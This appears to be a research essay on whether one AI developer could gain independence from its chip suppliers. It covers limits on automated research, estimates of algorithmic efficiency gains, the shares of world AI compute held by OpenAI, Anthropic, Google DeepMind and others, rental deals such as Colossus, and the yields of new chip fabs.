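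Some limits on research speed have little to do with the number of chips. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that duplicated work could delay explosive progress even after AI takes over research. Forethought's penalty for parallel research already allows for this duplication. Another limit is the months it takes to train each new model. A project held back by either limit might gain little from more chips, and the same is true of its rivals. In that case, slow progress would not be evidence that suppliers had leverage over the project.

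### Experiments that could settle it

The most direct test would be to randomly assign teams at an AI company different amounts of research labour and compute, then compare how far each improved its algorithms. Whitfill and Wu planned trials like this. Cunningham and colleagues note that such trials would be expensive and suggest using AI systems in place of human researchers. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

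The survey could show which input managers value more, but it would be poor at finding a ceiling. Doubling the number of researchers gives such similar results at ρ = −1 and ρ = 0 that an error of a few percentage points would hide the difference. Using AI in place of people would make a ceiling much easier to detect, because a company can multiply AI labour by 100 in an afternoon. With α = 0.5 and compute for experiments fixed, that increase would make progress twice as fast at ρ = −1, six times at −0.2 and ten times at 0. Those results would be easy to tell apart, provided the extra AI systems did not repeat one another's work.

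Researchers have started building small versions of this test. In the *RSIGym* (2026) environment, an AI agent tries to improve models on a limited budget that pays for generating data, training candidate models and evaluating them. The agent can check its balance at any time, and when the money runs out, even a training run in progress stops. Experimenters can change the budget while keeping everything else the same. If they also varied the number of agents or how long each could think, they could see how far extra thinking makes up for a smaller budget.

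*TasteVal* (2026) compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts. The AI researcher chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs the experiments. Each attempt has 40 hours of computing on a single H100 and a time limit of 120 hours. Because compute is limited, a better score should mostly reflect a better choice of experiments. Repeating the test with different amounts of compute would show how many extra hours of computing a weaker researcher needs to match a stronger one. Davidson's argument about smarter researchers requires this exchange rate between judgement and compute.

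Results from small tests may not apply to large models. A training run on 10,000 H100s for 90 days uses 540,000 times as much computing as one attempt at *TasteVal*. An AI that learns a lot from 40 H100-hours of experiments might learn very little about a model of that size. To check, someone would have to select improvements using small experiments and then train a large model with them, and only a few companies have enough chips to do that.

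Those companies also have information that would reduce the uncertainty without any new experiment. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for AI researchers. Several years of these figures would replace the fixed ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to assume. They would also show whether companies are already running fewer experiments as their AI researchers improve, or buying more chips to keep those researchers busy.

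## How much more existing chips could do with better algorithms

A shortage of experiments may slow the search for better algorithms, but it doesn't determine how much algorithms can improve. A leading AI project that could get no more chips would lose little if new algorithms eventually let its existing chips do 1,000 times as much as they do today. But if most gains from better algorithms appear only in ever larger training runs, the lack of new chips would hold back the project's software as well as its hardware.

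### A year of work on a fixed fleet

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the use of an estimated 1.74 million H100e. One H100e has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. If OpenAI's chips averaged 40% of their peak for a year (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds), together they would perform:

1.74 × 10⁶ × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁸ operations

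The largest published estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the fleet could complete about 87 runs of that size in a year if it did nothing else.

This figure is for 8-bit arithmetic. Developers often train with more precise 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at about half the speed. Estimates of training compute usually count operations regardless of precision, so the fleet might be enough for 87 such runs at 8-bit precision or only 43 at 16-bit.

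| Software efficiency | Equivalent runs a year, 8-bit | Equivalent runs a year, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 87 | 43 |
| 10 times today's | 870 | 430 |
| 1,000 times today's | 87,000 | 43,000 |

A company would also need some of its chips for experiments and customers. At the pace Epoch AI estimates, the world's AI computing power grows 10-fold in just under two years and 1,000-fold in just under six. If rivals' software didn't improve, a 10-fold software gain would make up for about two years without new chips, and a 1,000-fold gain for about six. But their software would improve too, so the company's would have to improve faster.

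### How fast efficiency has improved

Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency include gains from better training data as well as better algorithms. Analysts usually work from released models, and they need to know each model's release date, capability and training compute. Companies often keep the training compute secret.

The simplest way to estimate algorithmic progress is to choose a level of ability, find the models that reached it with the least compute in successive years, and draw a line through them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an example of how unreliable this can be with few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a 244-million-fold gain in a year. Analysts can get steadier results by fitting an equation to many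 models, but then they have to assume how compute, ability and time are related.

The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 analysis of models from 2012 to 2023, led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. It found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. With updated data, the 95% range is 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The analysis covers only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it leaves out most of what developers have done since to make models reason. It also assumes that all developers had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimate several times too high or too low.

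Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 38 tests into a single ability score for each of 179 models. They then used the equation:

C = k × log F + b

In this estimate, a model's score is C = k ln F + b, where F is its training compute, k is how much extra compute raises the score, and b is the quality of the software. Comparing large and small models within three generations of Meta's LLaMA, each of which used a single training recipe, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, a year. The result depends heavily on k. Using only the LLaMA 2 models gives a factor of 4, and using only the LLaMA 3.1 models gives 20. With statistical error, the range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

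This method also gives an estimate of how fast a project's models could improve if it could not enlarge its training runs. The best models' scores rose by about 0.55 a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimate that scores would have risen by about 0.3 a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, if training compute had stayed fixed. At the central estimate, better software alone would sustain a little more than half the recent pace.

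MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. It fits a trend to the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and finds a gain of 16- to 60-fold a year, including gains from post-training, which follows the initial stage of training. However, it measures how little compute developers need to reach an ability that someone else already has, which is easier than reaching it first. They can use distillation, for example, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one, but a leading project has no better model to copy. Epoch AI cites an early case of distillation, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of its training compute.

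Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithms, including post-training, become 10 times as efficient each year, and it sees an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. It allowed for some developers tailoring their models to the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

| Yearly gain | Time to a 10-fold gain | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
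| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 3 years |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.7 years |

These rates come from mostly human research. If automation made software progress eight times as fast, which is Forethought's median estimate, even the threefold rate would produce a 1,000-fold gain in a little over nine months. But that assumes the rate would hold in a project that had stopped adding chips.

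### Gains that appear only in large training runs

All of these estimates assume that an efficiency gain is the same multiplier in a small training run as in a huge one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption for pre-training.

Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. They undid its improvements one at a time, such as the way it keeps track of word order, and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements had each cut the compute needed by less than half. Their gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains would make the modern model 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design before the transformer, but the measured figure was 7.9. After including gains from other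 research, such as better data, they reached a total of about 76 times, compared with the roughly 22,000 times that the 2024 analysis had implied for 2012 to 2023.

To explain the difference, they trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes. The transformers improved faster as compute grew. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly weak level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a stronger one. They extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, an early transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. Later changes to the transformer hardly affected how fast it improved with scale.

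The other gain that depended on scale came from correcting how developers split extra compute between model size and training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised spending most of it on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed with their Chinchilla model that training data should grow just as fast as model size. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction made training 3.7 times as efficient at the 2023 scale. Everything else they include contributes a further factor of 2.6, bringing the total efficiency gain to about 3,360-fold. They compare the gains on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply, and on that scale the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. In a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, all the innovations together might improve efficiency only about 20-fold.

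A developer can therefore appear to make rapid algorithmic progress without discovering anything. If it keeps the same modern algorithm and enlarges its training runs about fourfold a year, its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays the same.

The exact numbers are uncertain. The largest experiments used around 10¹⁷ operations, so the result for 2023 extrapolates the trend to about 100,000 times as many. If the difference between the two trends were 25% larger or smaller, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, with the curves still matching the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations. Researchers also spent years learning how to scale transformers, and similar work on LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training. But in all the variations Gundlach and colleagues tried,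 the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain.

They may even have underestimated the effect, because they assume a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute. One of them estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations.

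Gains from better data could depend less on scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared advances in model design since GPT-2 with those in public training data between 2019 and 2025. Better data made the larger difference in their small-scale tests, though they call it naive to conclude that most progress came from data. Epoch AI also points to a recent year in which models improved although training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than larger runs do. This is encouraging for a project without new chip deliveries. But the gains from better data may also vary with scale. Forethought mentions research suggesting that filtering out poor data helps small training runs and hurts very large ones.

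### What a project without new chips would lose

A project whose chip fleet stopped growing would keep its existing efficiency gains but miss the further gains its algorithms would have shown in larger training runs. Using an earlier version of Gundlach's figures, Forethought calculates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew. If every run had been held at 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months. Nearly all of the progress at that fixed size came from the one-time switch to transformers, so a project that already uses them can't count on similar progress.

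Epoch AI argues that earlier estimates of r, the returns to software research, need two corrections. First, some of them assume that efficiency triples each year. Changing this to a 10-fold gain would roughly double r, because r compares the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort. Second, the estimates credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. Going by the doubling times of 7 and 13 months, correcting this would cut r by a little under half, so the two corrections would nearly cancel out.

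Forethought had already allowed for some of this by multiplying r by 9/16 (0.56) to adjust for the loss of ever larger machines. The later calculation implies almost the same factor, 7/13 (0.54), though this may be a coincidence, since Forethought's figure comes from image recognition and the later one from language models. Still, applying the full correction for scale to Forethought's final estimate of 1.2 would probably count the same problem twice.

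Training runs could also keep growing for a while on a fixed fleet. If OpenAI devoted its whole end-2025 fleet to a single run for three months, that run would use about 22 times as much compute as the largest published estimate for a training run, or 11 times as much with 16-bit arithmetic. Training runs have grown about fourfold a year, so the fleet could support about two more years of growth at that rate. But a run that size would leave no chips for experiments, AI researchers or paying customers for three months. In practice, the project would use a smaller share of its fleet, so its runs would stop growing sooner.

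Larger runs also make better algorithms easier to find. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, written by a team at the University of Chicago, reviewed past advances, ran some small tests, and found that researchers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the most important advances. An idea that saves almost no compute in a small test may save a great deal in a large run, so a project that could run only small tests might discard it.

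Forethought thinks the dependence of algorithmic progress on scale could mean either less or more future progress on existing chips. Past progress at fixed compute was slower than analysts had believed, which is a reason to expect less in future. But if new algorithms become worthwhile at each larger scale, the past is also a poorer guide, and there may be many algorithms that work well at 10²⁷ operations but that nobody has had the compute to look for. The later chip deliveries stop, the more of these algorithms the project could use.

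Epoch AI thinks the evidence on scale makes a software explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out. It suggests a chance of about 15% that automated research would produce a 100,000-fold software gain within a year, which is towards the low end of Davidson's 10% to 40% for a gain of the same size.

### How far software is from its limits

Davidson and Houlden estimate that 6 to 16 tenfold improvements will remain after AI research is fully automated. They start by comparing AI training with human learning. They assume that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, so growing up and becoming an expert over 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, takes about 10²⁴ operations. They assume that the first AI able to automate AI research will need 10²⁸ operations to train. Human learning would then be 10,000 times as efficient as the AI's, though they allow a range of 100 to 1,000,000.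 OpenAI's end-2025 chip fleet could perform 10²⁸ operations in 84 days at 40% of its 8-bit peak.

They then estimate how far AI could surpass human learning.

| Source of further improvement | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| Far more data for a network the size of the brain | 10–100,000 |
| More time on relevant material | 3–10 |
| Better teaching material | 3–300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 |
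| Combining the strengths of different people | 3–10 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3–30 |
| Better coordination between AI systems | 3–10 |

Multiplied together, these gains amount to 4 to 14 tenfold improvements. Davidson and Houlden lower the top figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap, then add the 2 to 6 tenfold improvements needed to match human learning. They describe much of this as guesswork.

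The widest range in the table, for more data, relies on applying the Chinchilla result to the brain. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but, at one piece of data a second, sees only about 10⁹ pieces in 30 years. Chinchilla suggests 20 pieces for every connection. On this reasoning, a smaller network with more data could match the brain with about 30,000 times less training compute, or roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single H100 could do in a day. This is hard to believe, which suggests that a rule for transformers doesn't carry over to brains. Forethought does say that its gains refer to greater ability from the same compute, and that the compute needed to train an equally able AI may fall by much less. But leaving out this line lowers the bottom of the total range only from six to five tenfold improvements.

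The estimate of the brain's computation is uncertain too. If it is ten times too low, the gap between AI and human learning shrinks by a factor of ten. The comparison also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the brain's learning algorithm. It is still a fair comparison of training compute, because the 10²⁸ operations also leave out the experiments used to develop the AI's algorithm. But we can infer little from it about how long it would take to find an algorithm as good as the brain's.

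Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that AI has become much better in the last few years at learning from a limited number of examples. He thinks developers have mainly given it more and better data. Humans learn from far fewer examples, so much more efficient learning is possible, but if Patel is right, past progress doesn't show that AI is getting closer to it.

A project without new chips might not need to get close to the limits of better algorithms. A 1,000-fold gain takes three tenfold improvements, half as many as in Forethought's lowest estimate. Matching human learning would be more than enough if the gap between AI and humans is 10,000-fold, but if it is only 100-fold, AI would have to learn much more efficiently than humans do. A 1,000-fold gain would still be unusually large. The largest past gain Forethought cites is a 100-fold fall over three years in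 the compute needed to match GPT-2.

### How to narrow the range

The most useful measurement would be how much the best model that a fixed amount of compute can produce improves each year. Most existing estimates measure how little compute a developer needs to repeat an old result. The two measurements are equivalent only if efficiency gains don't depend on scale.

A developer could measure how much compute newer methods save at different scales by training models with the algorithms and data of 2023 and of 2026, in all four combinations, at 10²⁰, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations. If the newer methods saved the same proportion of compute at every scale, past rates of progress would be a reasonable guide for a project with no new chips. If the savings grew steadily with scale, those rates would be too optimistic. Comparing the four combinations would also show how much of the improvement came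 from data.

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments on eight older Nvidia chips in three days. A leading company could run much larger experiments using little of its computing time. At 40% of peak speed, OpenAI's end-2025 fleet could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 minutes, so a hundred runs of that size would use the equivalent of 20 hours of the whole fleet's time, or 40 hours with 16-bit arithmetic.

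The developer should also record how long each run takes, because some improvements save time and energy without reducing the number of operations. These improvements would let a fixed fleet do more work, but most estimates of algorithmic progress omit them. Keeping the chips busier would also help, though a fleet running at 40% of its peak could gain at most a factor of 2.5 this way.

Post-training would be harder to measure. Forethought notes that the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models works poorly on small models, which suggests that its benefits depend on scale. This training is valuable largely because it also makes models better at tasks they didn't practise, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that improvement.

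## How much of the world's AI computing power one developer could control

Better algorithms multiply the compute a project already has, so its lead also depends on its share of the world's chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to roughly 11% of the world's operating AI compute. Its software would have had to be about eight times as efficient as everyone else's for its effective compute to exceed theirs combined. A developer with 40% would need software only 1.5 times as efficient. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, an eightfold lead equals about 11 months of progress, and a 1.5-fold lead equals about two months.

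### Owning, renting and using chips

Epoch AI counts the owners and users of AI chips separately. When OpenAI rents chips from Microsoft, *AI Chip Owners* lists them under Microsoft, while the companion count of users lists them under OpenAI. The count of users includes all the chips a company has available, even if some sit idle.

To end its dependence on outside suppliers, a project would also need to be able to move its chips from one job to another. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) suggests that this capacity may be up to a quarter as large as OpenAI's fleet, but OpenAI probably couldn't switch it to research, so Epoch leaves it out of OpenAI's total. Epoch includes the equivalent capacity at Anthropic's cloud partners, roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025, because Anthropic pays for it.

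Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025. The last column compares them with a world total of 16 million H100e.

| Developer | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
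| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI's figure is the firmest of the large ones because the company disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI converts this capacity into chips by assuming that OpenAI added chips in the same mix that Nvidia was selling. An H100, with its share of the surrounding equipment, draws about 1,450 watts. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s. The mix averages roughly 900 H100 equivalents per megawatt, for a total of 1.74 million. If OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts included cooling, the total would be just over 1 million, but Epoch gives this only a 10% chance. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives 1.64 million.

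The estimate for Anthropic relies on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. Because a competitor may have reasons to understate Anthropic's capacity, Epoch allows for a larger error. About half of that capacity was Amazon's Trainium2 chip, which does less computing per watt than Nvidia's latest chips. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic having almost three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, unless much of Anthropic's growth came late in the year or its chips were much cheaper.

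Nobody knows exactly how many chips were running worldwide. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) starts from about 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025. If chips take a quarter to install, 16 million were operating, and the five developers used about 38% of them. If installation takes two quarters, the total drops to 12 million and OpenAI's share rises to 15%. The five developers' combined share would then approach half, though the longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta.

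Total compute is an imperfect guide to research strength because developers also need compute to serve customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025. Anthropic put at least 66% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 into training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If Anthropic had divided its end-2025 compute the same way, it would have had about 790,000 H100e for research, not far behind OpenAI's 870,000.

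Ownership is much more concentrated than use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned compute equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none.

### Renting a rival's data center

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, and part of the larger Colossus 2. Both belong to SpaceX, which had acquired Anthropic's competitor xAI. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. That is nearly a quarter as much compute as Anthropic's fleet had five months earlier. Willison (2026) reports from SpaceX's prospectus that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with the capacity arriving over May and June. That is $15 billion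 a year, more than double Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025. Either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

The two companies have since expanded the arrangement, which Tom's Hardware values at up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything. Anthropic expects full delivery in December 2026. Neither side can cancel during initial periods that end in January and March 2027, but after that either can again cancel with 90 days' notice.

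Google also rents from SpaceX, although it owns more AI compute than anyone. From October 2026 it pays $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI counts as about 280,000 H100e. That is $4.50 per H100e-hour, around three times the going rate for long contracts in August 2025. If Anthropic pays the same price, it gets about 940,000 H100e for $3.1 billion a month, a little under half of what Epoch expects both Colossus sites to hold in early 2027.

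Leasing therefore lets a developer that can pay take a large amount of compute from a rival within weeks, but the developer can also lose it within months. SpaceX would give up about $37 billion a year in rent by cancelling, but it might still cancel if it came to see Anthropic as a threat to its own AI business or found another tenant at the same price.

### If the leaders keep growing faster than the industry

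OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI asks what would happen if this continued. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute between them. Each year their fleets grow fourfold and the world's threefold, so after t years their share is:

20% × (4/3)^t

This gives 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. The result is very sensitive to the growth rates. For example, Epoch's seven-month doubling time for the world's compute implies 3.3-fold yearly growth instead of threefold.

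| Yearly growth of developers | Yearly growth of world | Two developers after 2.5 years | Two developers after 5 years | One developer, starting at 11%, after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 41% | 84% | 46% |
| 4-fold | 3.3-fold | 32% | 52% | 29% |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 29% | 43% | 24% |

Even at the fastest of these rates, a developer with OpenAI's share would need more than five years to reach half of the world's compute. Epoch acknowledges that two years of data on one company are weak evidence of a trend.

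In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world would have computing power equivalent to 100 million Nvidia H100 chips by December 2027, with the two or three largest AI companies each using 15–20% of it. Its growth rate of 2.25-fold a year now looks low, since tripling each year from 16 million would give 144 million by then. Its estimate of company shares may be closer, since OpenAI will have about 19% if it keeps quadrupling its computing power each year while the world's total triples.

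Epoch has not yet made a formal estimate for 2026, but the plans it has collected are consistent with another fourfold increase. OpenAI intended to spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple its 2025 budget, and some analysts expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 gigawatts each by December. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, including the compute it rented to Anthropic.

### Where that growth runs out

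A developer with 80% of the world's compute could not quadruple its compute in a year when the world's total only tripled, because it would need more chips than existed. Well before it reached that share, its growth would depend on how fast the whole industry could make chips and build data centers.

Epoch AI estimates that total capital spending on AI will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or nearly 1% of world output and 3% of American GDP. This spending takes up most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the construction. Their spending has grown about 70% a year, and AI chips deliver about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so the number of H100e the industry can buy roughly doubles each year.

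If the leading developers already used nearly all the world's compute and still wanted to quadruple theirs each year, the industry would have to buy four times as many H100e each year as the year before. With chips improving at 30% a year, spending would have to triple annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $29 trillion in 2030, more than a quarter of current world GDP. Epoch concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

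People who expect an industrial explosion wouldn't regard the ceiling as permanent. But a project would have to raise world output, or at least the output of chip factories and power plants, before it could keep quadrupling its compute. Until then, it would rely on the suppliers it was trying to outgrow. The leader wouldn't necessarily lose its position in a slowdown, because chip fleets would keep growing for years even with constant spending, and every rival would face the same limit.

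### Ways to get a larger share

The simplest way for a developer to control more computing power is to earn more than its rivals and outbid them. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from $9 billion at the start of 2026 to $81 billion at the end of October, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). Before setting its share price, Anthropic expected to raise about $84.6 billion after fees from the share sale and a linked sale to business partners, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports. This would pay for about one month of the world's AI capital spending, so even one of the largest share sales in history can let a developer rent much more computing power but not buy the industry.

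Buying compute in a hurry also costs more. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) links this spending to the company's swing from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to a loss of $567 million.

Long contracts are cheaper and harder for either side to escape. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, some lasting until 2045, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. It must pay Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. A developer could in theory sign enough of these contracts to leave little computing power for anyone else, but OpenAI would have needed the equivalent of another 22 Colossus 1s to reach half of the world's compute at the end of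 2025. It would have had to persuade the owners of that capacity to lease it, and most of them build AI models of their own.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to Anthropic, invest in it, buy its models and compete with it. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from its orders. Anthropic's software can move work between chips from four makers, which makes it harder for any one cloud provider to stop its research. Nvidia, Google, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range*. The shares give these suppliers a financial interest in Anthropic's success but no direct say in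 what it does, because they carry no votes.

Anthropic is trying to rely less on these competitors through a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which other partners find the sites and power and run the data centers, though Anthropic would still lease the computing capacity from them. Global Data Center Hub (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while its signed leases that had yet to begin came to $321.4 billion. Some of its landlords depend on lenders, and Anthropic warns that if their financing fails, they may deliver capacity late, raise the price or not deliver at all.

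Google has gained more than any other company from designing its own chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI attributes Google's lead in owned computing power to these chips, which provide the equivalent of almost 4 million Nvidia H100s out of Google's total of 5 million. Using TPUs also spares Google the profit margin that other buyers pay Nvidia. But designing chips doesn't add factory capacity, and manufacturing them independently is much harder.

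Google could also increase DeepMind's share of world compute without acquiring more chips. DeepMind used a little under half of the 3.4 million H100e Google had running at the end of 2025, and the rest served cloud customers, advertising, search and other products. If Google gave DeepMind all of this compute, DeepMind's share would rise from 10% to 21%. Google would have to abandon profitable businesses and break contracts with customers such as Anthropic, so it would probably do this only if it thought winning the AI race was worth more than all those businesses and contracts. SpaceX could similarly free up compute for SpaceXAI by ending its agreement with Anthropic, which it can do with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end. If Anthropic is renting about 940,000 H100e by then, taking them back would roughly double the compute SpaceXAI has for itself.

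Even if all five developers in the table had merged, they would have had only about 38% of operating compute. American antitrust law prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and a merger of the leading developers would be an obvious target. The law is less of an obstacle to a company that grows by attracting customers. It could even protect a developer from the companies that rent it compute, because competitors that agreed among themselves to refuse it compute could be breaking the law. Anthropic's owners can also refuse a takeover. Its founders will control 50.1% of the votes, and according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* (2026), outside shareholders could not force a sale.

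A government could overcome some of these obstacles by ordering companies to pool their chips. The United States has by far the most to pool, since its five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI compute, though some of their data centers are abroad. Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies together own just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and those they rent abroad. A Chinese state project that combined everything they own would therefore have had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025. An American project could have had several times as much as any single developer, but it would have had to take chips from paying customers and the rest of the technology industry.

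### Signs that one developer was breaking away

The figures for the end of 2026 will be the first test. If OpenAI's fleet quadruples and the world's triples, OpenAI will have about 7 million of 48 million H100e, or 14.5%, which would continue the trend. A share above 20% would mean that one developer was gaining share much faster than before. Analysts would then need to check whether the developer controlled the extra chips and was using them for research, since a company could also gain share by serving more customers.

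A developer's contract terms would matter as much as the number of chips it uses. If the companies it rents from can reclaim a large part of its computing capacity on 90 days' notice, it still depends on them, however much capacity it has. Owning the chips, or holding leases that the chips' owners cannot cancel, would be stronger evidence of independence, especially if no single company supplied most of the capacity.

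Rivals' behaviour might be the earliest warning that one developer is gaining control of much of the world's AI computing power. Epoch published its estimates for December 2025 in September 2026, and a developer could add a lot of computing power in nine months. It would be visible sooner if rental prices rose suddenly while competitors failed to renew their leases or rented out their own data centers. SpaceX's deals with Anthropic partly fit this pattern, but SpaceX was still expanding Colossus 2 and kept about 1.1 million H100e for its own AI work in mid-2026, more than it had used at the end of 2025.

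## How long it takes and what it costs to make advanced chips independently

Other companies, mostly TSMC, make almost all the chips a leading AI project uses, whether it owns or rents them. The project could try to build its own factory. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, is attempting this in Texas through Terafab, a joint venture with the carmaker Tesla. Elon Musk runs both SpaceX and Tesla. If a developer could go from bare ground to working chips in a year, suppliers would have little time to use any power they had over it, but if it needs four years and other companies' machines at every step, it will stay dependent for most of the period in which the race might be decided.

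### Why a new factory's first chips mostly fail

A leading-edge fab is a factory that makes chips with the most advanced process in commercial use. It starts with blank silicon wafers 30 centimetres across. Machines coat a wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, etch the pattern into the surface, add a thin layer of metal or insulator and polish the result flat before starting the next layer. An advanced processor has around 80 patterned layers and takes more than 1,000 steps.

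Small errors add up over that many steps. If each of 1,000 steps succeeds 99.9% of the time, only 37% of the chips come through all of them. At 99.99%, 90% do. The share of chips that work is the yield, and a simple formula relates it to the chip's area, A, and the number of fatal defects per square centimetre, D:

Yield = e^(−A × D)

Large chips are affected most, and AI processors are about as large as chips get. One phase of a leading-edge fab typically handles about 20,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's Terafab*. A wafer fits roughly 60 processors of 8.25 square centimetres, about the size of the one in Nvidia's H100.

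| Defects per cm² | Yield, 1 cm² phone chip | Yield, 8.25 cm² AI processor | Working AI processors a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% | 0.2 million |
| 0.2 | 82% | 19% | 2.8 million |
| 0.1 | 90% | 44% | 6.3 million |
| 0.05 | 95% | 66% | 9.5 million |

Chip makers can salvage some defective processors by switching off the faulty part and selling the rest. Even so, the same factory with the same machines could supply a leading AI project several times over or produce almost no usable chips, depending on its defect rate.

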